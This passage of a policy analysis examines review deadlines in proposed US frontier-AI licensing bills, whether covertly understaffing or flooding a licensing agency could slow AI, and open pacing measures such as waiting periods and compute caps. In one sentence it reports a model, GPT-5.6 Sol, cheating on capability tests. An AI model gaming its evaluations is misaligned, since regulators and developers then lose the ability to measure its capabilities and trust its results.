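The extension would cut the share of models released without a finished review by almost two-thirds at 24 applications a year, but by only about a sixth at 29, because a little more time wouldn't make up for the shortage of staff. If the agency dropped overdue cases and started on the next ones, fewer would be late, but the dropped cases would never get a full review.

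An extension also postpones the choice of default, because the law must still specify what happens when the extra time runs out. Anthropic's framework gives the government more power than OpenAI's, which was published eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic's framework proposes aircraft-style testing, in which officials could block or reverse the release of a model that fails.

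### Time limits in the congressional proposals

Hashim and colleagues compare the three congressional proposals and mention no review deadline or default rule in any of them. The MONITOR Act requires approval before each release, so unless Congress adds a different default, a developer whose review is delayed would have to wait.

If the SAFE AI Act passed, the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to stop a model. But until most of the Act's other measures took effect, the government would rely largely on voluntary testing to find dangerous models.

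The July text of the FRONTIER Act limits how long the government can keep a model off the market. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order.

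These limits have the same effect as deemed approval, because the restriction ends if officials do nothing. A provisional order followed by a final one would last 135 days at most. To keep a model off the market for longer, officials would need about four new findings a year. If each finding took a team of six evaluators ten weeks, the team would have 20 days free before the next one was due. An agency with three such teams would need most of one team's time for a single model. Officials could reduce the work by relying on earlier tests, if the courts accepted a finding based on those tests as new.

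According to the summary, federal officials also could not use any other power to restrict a frontier model on the same grounds. If an order lapsed because Commerce was short of staff, another department could not replace it with one of its own.

The bill also sets deadlines for the regulator's own rules. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees. The U.S. House of Representatives text would give the new Under Secretary 180 days to issue three sets of rules, covering developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of private assessors, and which changes to a model count as substantial. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a single line in the definitions creates the Under Secretary's position. The department would have to fill the job, hire staff and write the rules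 within the same 180 days.

Developers would have to publish their frameworks within a year of the law's passage. If the rules for those frameworks came six months late, developers would have almost no time to comply. If the licensing rules came late, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed assessor before any existed.

Congress could make such delays less likely by tying missed deadlines to a consequence that the regulated industry dislikes. A 1984 law banned companies from burying various hazardous wastes unless the EPA set treatment standards by certain dates. Industry therefore wanted the rules on time, and the EPA issued the last major set on the day of the deadline, in May 1990.

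An earlier Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would have set a 90-day deadline for reviewing AI models. Senator Mitt Romney introduced it with four colleagues from both parties. Developers would have run a government-designed test for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers, and a new office in the Commerce Department could then have reviewed the results. The 90 days would have started when the office accepted the developer's notice, so the office could have delayed the start by finding the notice incomplete.

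The office would not have to review every model, so it could skip some when busy. If it prohibited a release, the developer could request a second review, also limited to 90 days, and then appeal to the Secretary, who would have another 90. Including five days to notify the developer after each review, the whole process could take 280 days. At its 2026 pace, OpenAI would release four more flagship models in that time. Second reviews would take priority, so each refusal could make developers with new models wait longer.

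The U.S. Senate bill would have let the office hire up to 50 people outside the normal federal pay rules. That is about as many evaluators as 17 ten-week reviews a year would require, and the office's reviewers would have had less work because developers would have run the tests. But the bill's section on reviews set no consequence for finishing a review late.

### Who bears the cost of a missed deadline

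| If the agency is late | Who bears the cost | How the agency can avoid the consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer waits | The developer and its customers | It faces none |
| The developer can sue | The developer, and others in the queue if it wins | Pleading a shortage of staff |
| The model counts as approved | The public, if the model is dangerous | Calling applications incomplete, or refusing them |
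| The model counts as refused | The developer, which can go to court | Issuing orders that only buy time |
| The developer waits and gets its fee back | The developer and the agency | Persuading the developer to suspend the clock |
| A private assessor takes over | The developer pays, and the public bears the risk of a lenient assessor | Delaying the start of the clock |

Making the agency refund fees when it misses a deadline could worsen a staff shortage. If fees from 17 applications a year had to support 50 evaluators, each refund of about $1.35 million would cost the agency the funding for three of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new fee caps carry a similar risk. A law could avoid this risk by having the Treasury pay the refunds, though the agency would then have less reason to meet its deadlines.

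The rule for missed deadlines also affects who asks Congress for more evaluators. If developers have to wait for the review to finish, they have a strong reason to lobby for a larger agency, as drug companies did in 1992. If they can release their models anyway, they gain little from faster reviews, and the people at risk from an untested model may not know that the agency missed its deadline.

Congress could set different defaults for different kinds of application. A minor update to a licensed model could go ahead if the agency had not responded within 30 days, as changes to a phone mast can after 60, provided that the agency could still recall the update. A developer with a new flagship model could have to wait for a decision, while the agency published the reason for the delay and the number of evaluators working on the case. Congress would need to define minor updates carefully, because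 developers would try to present new models as updates. Releasing a model's weights should always require an explicit decision from the agency, since no later order could take them back.

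## Whether starving or flooding a licensing agency could slow AI

Someone who wants slower AI development but cannot win support for a pause could try to get the same result through a licensing agency's backlog. They would first help pass a law requiring a licence for frontier models, which many legislators could support as a safety check. They would then keep the agency understaffed, or swamp it with filings, objections and lawsuits, until developers waited months or years for permission. Nobody would have to defend a pause, because the law would provide for a review and the delay would look like ordinary bureaucracy.

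### Who has proposed it

The prominent 2026 proposals for slowing AI would do so openly, through waiting periods, limits on computing power or an international agreement, and none relies on an overloaded agency. A plan that depends on concealment could have silent supporters, so the lack of a prominent advocate does not prove that nobody favours it.

AI safety campaigners have publicly asked for measures that an agency with too few evaluators would struggle to provide. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards and compulsory independent evaluation.

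Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, comes closer to welcoming a backlog. Grace thinks that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding excessive regulation, and that although badly designed rules would often cause "unintended slowing", the harm from this would be tiny by comparison. Grace does not propose causing delay deliberately, and a secret plan to do so would fit badly with Grace's wish to tell the public more about the dangers of AI.

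Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that critics accuse the company of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture when it calls for regulation. Regulatory capture here means using the rules to protect established companies, a different charge from secretly slowing everyone down. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Leicht expects further accusations against supporters of "pacing", the deliberate control of how fast AI develops, because they have not agreed on what it would involve. Such suspicions give legislators a reason to write safeguards against a hidden plan to slow AI, though they are not evidence that one exists.

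### How governments weaken their own agencies

Legal scholars have studied deliberate underresourcing mainly as a way to loosen regulation. Freeman and Jacobs (2021), in *Structural Deregulation*, describe presidents who leave posts empty, sideline experts, move money elsewhere, damage an agency's reputation or keep it occupied with "busywork". They consider the first Trump administration perhaps the most extreme recent example, but Richard Nixon and Ronald Reagan also weakened agencies, using methods ranging from withholding money to deliberate understaffing.

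A president can weaken an agency while mostly avoiding the public procedures usually required to repeal a rule and the lawsuits that may follow. This is partly because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts matters of management and personnel from its rule-making requirements. The damage also lasts, since the next president has to spend time rebuilding the agency. Freeman and Jacobs warn that a president of any party could use these methods.

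Noll (2022), in *Administrative Sabotage*, defines sabotage as action by an agency's leaders that is intended to kill or nullify a programme Congress told them to run. Slow or lazy administration and bias towards industry do not qualify. Noll's main example is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau under Mick Mulvaney, who took over in late 2017 and had once sponsored a bill to abolish it. As its head, he requested no money for its operations, assigned political appointees to shadow its senior civil servants, and delayed or withdrew major rules on payday loans and other products. The bureau also supported a lawsuit that challenged its own structure.

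Noll argues that presidents do this because Congress rarely agrees to repeal a programme, while the White House has gained more control over the agencies. Supporters of a covert AI slowdown would have a similar motive, since they would be using an agency to get what Congress would not give them openly. But whereas lenders gained freedom when the consumer bureau stopped working, a stalled AI agency would restrict developers if they needed its permission to release a model.

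Noll's emphasis on intent also helps distinguish a deliberate plan from neglect. The bipartisan Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how well AI systems do AI research and add that ability to its pre-deployment tests. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the announcement from Rep. George Whitesides's office, lists these tasks but mentions no money or staff for them. If Congress kept adding such duties without funding them, it could overload the centre even if every sponsor wanted the centre to succeed.

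### The case for a hidden slowdown

A backlog delays every model awaiting approval, without requiring anyone to agree on how dangerous each one is. This is an advantage because experts have no reliable way to decide which models are too dangerous. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. A law that banned models above some level of danger would lead to prolonged disputes about where to set that level.

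Supporters of delay could also slow approvals without cutting the agency's budget. They could let Congress pass a licensing law and then block any budget increase, which takes far less political strength than passing a pause. The Commerce Department's testing centre can afford about 22 staff on its $10 million a year. With the others building tests, training or doing other work, that is enough for one six-person review team, which could finish about five ten-week reviews a year.

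A later government could not quickly undo the shortage. Hiring an evaluator and getting them a security clearance can take most of a year, and the backlog would keep growing in the meantime. An agency that received 17 applications a year and finished five would have about 24 undecided after two years. If a new government then raised its capacity to 26 reviews a year and applications kept arriving at the same rate, the agency would need over two and a half years to clear the backlog, unless developers withdrew some applications.

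Replacing lost staff would be slow, but Congress can end the resulting delay without waiting for new hires. It could exempt certain models from the licence or let developers go ahead when a review is late, and either change could take effect the day it became law. The shortage would therefore restrict developers only as long as Congress and the president tolerated the delay.

### Filings, objections and lawsuits

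Outsiders could try to overload an agency even if it had enough money. An agency with 50 evaluators could run five review teams and finish 26 ten-week reviews a year, comfortably enough to handle 17 applications a year. If answering objections added five weeks to each review, it could finish only about 17. With a sixth extra week, it could finish only about 16, and the backlog would grow every year.

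Flooding the agency with objections works only if the law lets outsiders take part in licensing. If the law lets anyone demand a hearing before the agency grants a licence, a few determined groups could delay every model. If it only invites written comments, the agency can sort them by subject and answer thousands of similar ones together. AI would make objections easy to write, but it would also help officials sort them. Much of the extra work would fall to lawyers and case managers, whom the agency can hire more easily than evaluators.

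Lawsuits are less predictable. An outsider's lawsuit over an approval does not normally stop the release unless a judge suspends the licence, but it takes up the time of the agency's lawyers and may lead officials to write longer explanations in future cases. One successful suit can have more effect than many weak ones. The Calvert Cliffs ruling halted almost all new reactor licences for about 18 months.

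Congress can also restrict lawsuits meant to delay AI approvals. In November 2026 the Senate was considering a permitting bill that would sharply limit judges' power to review environmental decisions, according to Vladeck's *Congress Should Press Pause on BAAJA* (2026). The bill had reached the Senate floor without a hearing. Lawmakers who believed that activists were using lawsuits to hold up AI could write similar limits into a licensing law, which would also keep people with well-founded complaints about a dangerous model out of court.

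Developers could flood the agency too. A company that wanted to discredit the law could seek approval for every minor version of a model and then complain about the wait. Officials who had planned to use the backlog to slow AI would then give the company its best argument for repeal.

### The conditions for success

Starving or flooding a licensing agency could covertly slow AI only if several conditions held at once. The law would have to require developers to get permission and treat an unanswered application as refused. Developers would have to be unable to bypass the queue through courts or waivers, and fees could not fund more evaluators. Development would also have to be unable to continue inside companies or abroad.

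As of December 2026, no federal law requires developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model. The MONITOR Act would require it for each release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, instead proposed letting the government block or deter dangerous deployments. Under that system, a shortage of staff would let more models through, because officials would have to act to stop each one. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in the autumn was weaker still. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that it arguably made stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it already was. People who planned to slow AI by starving the regulator of staff would therefore first need to secure a strict licensing requirement, and could badly harm their own cause if Congress dropped that requirement from the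 bill at the last minute.

The MONITOR Act appears to set no review deadline, so an application the agency never answered would probably remain unapproved. Developers would have good reason to ask for deemed approval, which treats an application as approved if the agency doesn't decide in time. Any sign of a plan to deprive the agency of resources would strengthen their case.

Courts would at first help a plan to slow AI by starving the licensing agency, because judges often accept a staff shortage as an excuse for delay. They might be less patient if officials had created the shortage on purpose. In her 2025 ruling on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding, Judge Jackson called the administration's argument an attempt to starve the bureau. AI developers would also be stronger opponents in court than most people harmed by an agency's weakening, because they know exactly which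 model is waiting and what each week of delay costs them. A borrower, by comparison, may never learn that the bureau would have helped them.

Waivers are a bigger threat to the plan. A president who wanted a particular model released could press the agency to review it first or ask Congress to exempt it. Supporters of delay would need the president's support, or at least indifference, for as long as the plan lasted.

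Fees from developers would probably fill a gap in the agency's budget. One developer's share of the cost of 50 evaluators would be $4.6 million, which a company with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in about every eight hours. It would gladly pay that to avoid a long wait. Supporters of delay could block the fees, but they would then have to explain why a safety agency should refuse money for safety reviews. A hiring freeze or slow security clearances would be easier to disguise, because neither depends on the agency's income.

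The most damaging weakness is that companies can keep developing AI internally. Whitesides' office notes that the public does not always see the largest laboratories' most advanced systems. A licence required only for release would still let the laboratories use those systems to build the next generation.

Even a delay to internal use might achieve less than its supporters hope. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled a rule that would keep each improved model out of AI research for 60 to 90 days from January 2027. The rule delayed full automation of AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse. Delaying training had even less effect in Lifland's model. When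 a company postponed a large training run by six weeks but continued its other research, dangerous capabilities were delayed by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates that delay.

The agency would have no authority over foreign developers. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a domestic slowdown would still slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced research to steal. That is plausible for a delay of a few months. But Lifland considers many years of slowdown necessary, and for that the United States would probably need an agreement with China. It could not offer a secret backlog in such an agreement, because Chinese officials would have no reason to believe that the delay was deliberate or that it would last.

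### Objections and replies

An overloaded agency might approve dangerous models after a superficial review, just as patent examiners granted more patents when they were hurried. Westover expects reviews of safety arguments to go wrong in a similar way even without a staff shortage, because the arguments will be confusing and the pressure to continue will be strong. Companies may then carry on dangerously with a "stamp of approval". Developers with only five review slots a year between them would use the slots for their strongest models, which most need a careful review. This weakens a possible defence of the covert plan, that most models would be stuck in the queue, where they could do little harm.

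The queue would also favour companies with better access to officials, who could find out what was delaying their applications and ask for priority. Reviewing applications strictly in the order they arrive would reduce this advantage, but it would also prevent the agency from bringing forward an urgent security fix. Large companies could still reserve places by filing early for several models.

Political backlash could undo any delay gained this way. Congress and the president overhauled nuclear licensing in about two years after losing patience with it, and AI developers have more customers waiting than reactor builders did. Supporters' best reply is that a two-year delay would be valuable if AI became most dangerous during those years, but this assumes that the delay would apply to dangerous research and not just to sales.

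If a leaked message showed that one group had supported licensing in order to sabotage it, opponents could quote the message against every later request for evaluators, including requests from people who had nothing to do with the plan. Leicht expects politicians who have no well-designed way to slow AI to use a blunt one, such as shutting down a laboratory or banning new models. A failed licensing agency would leave them with fewer alternatives to such measures in an emergency.

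A real pause would need many of the people an understaffed agency had failed to hire, because someone has to measure whether a new model is much stronger than the last, inspect how companies use it and notice if they cheat. Some of that work could go to outside specialists, since checking how a company uses its chips takes different skills from testing a model's knowledge of biology. But evaluators who had spent two years working under a backlog would probably leave, and experienced replacements would be hard to find in a crisis.

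The main ethical objection is deception. Freeman and Jacobs argue that running down an agency out of public view conflicts with transparency and accountability, and Noll rejects the defence that a president's popular mandate makes sabotage legitimate. Congress, unlike a president, has the right to set a small budget. A legislator who openly said "I want few approvals, so I will fund few evaluators" would deceive nobody. The wrong is promising developers and the public a decision on the merits while making sure the agency can't make one.

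Someone who believes that AI could cause human extinction might accept that lie as the lesser harm. But this argument depends on the plan succeeding, which is unlikely unless the licence covers internal use and the government keeps the secret for years. Advocates may also have a better chance of winning by arguing honestly in public than such a person assumes. Hashim and colleagues report that a poll by the news site Transformer found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown.

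### Open ways to slow development

Leicht distinguishes three open methods of pacing. Input limits reduce the resources that go into AI development, safety gates require a developer to meet a standard before continuing, and speed limits cap progress over a given period. The covert plan would present a speed limit to the public as a safety gate.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause but argues that developers must slow down. The essay proposes that developers wait an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The wait is meant to stop AI systems from building their successors faster than people can follow. The company could still sell the model during this period if other rules allowed it.

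The number of free evaluators would not affect the length of this wait, since the clock would run whether or not anyone was reviewing the model. The agency would still need staff to decide which models were strong enough for the wait to apply and to check that companies were not using them early. Amodei also wants any decision to block a model to follow a well-defined process, to avoid arbitrary and secretive judgements, whereas a deliberate backlog would consist almost entirely of such judgements.

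Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. Lifland also wants a longer wait but sees some value in practising the method.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how inspectors could enforce such a rule. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact version of the model. Its staff could then use that version only for safety tests until a fixed number of days had passed, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. Training could continue in the meantime, because a ban on training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident, and a public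 body would later confirm or cancel that decision.

The growth limits in the SAFE AI Act draft could be stricter, because they could restrict how fast capabilities rise or how much computing power goes into development. A limit on capabilities depends on reliable measurement, which is difficult when models cheat on the tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. An under-resourced testing centre could not enforce such a limit. Computing power is easier to measure. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their chips, that independent auditors check the figures, and that companies then shift computing power from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work.

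The table compares estimates of how much these measures would delay AI. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than any human expert, and an intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress driven by AI that improves AI.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before use in AI research | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
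| 14-day wait before use in AI research | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

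These estimates are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used a model built by the AI Futures Project, which also published the work by Lifland and by Larsen and Dean. If that group misjudges how much AI speeds up research, all the estimates could be wrong in the same direction. The ranking is more believable than the numbers, since a cap restricts research all the time, while a wait only takes away the newest model.

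The "Pacing the Frontier" letter asks for less than any of these measures. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, which would make a slowdown possible without starting one. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed the letter by the time Whitesides introduced his bill.

A concealed delay has an advantage over a stated waiting period because it does not need a majority in favour of slowing AI. Legislators who would vote against a 90-day wait might vote for a safety review without asking how long it would take. A backlog could also grow well beyond any delay the developers would openly accept, whereas Amodei's 60 to 90 days is a figure that one of them chose. Although the motive would stay secret, developers would know exactly how long they had waited, and they would have reason to campaign against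 any delay long enough to matter.

For a delay of a few months, a stated period is better than a backlog in almost every way. It treats all developers alike, and Congress can lengthen it if the danger grows. Foreign governments can see it and may be willing to match it. It also gives evaluators a fixed time to test each model before its developer relies on it, whereas a model in a backlog spends most of the delay waiting for review.
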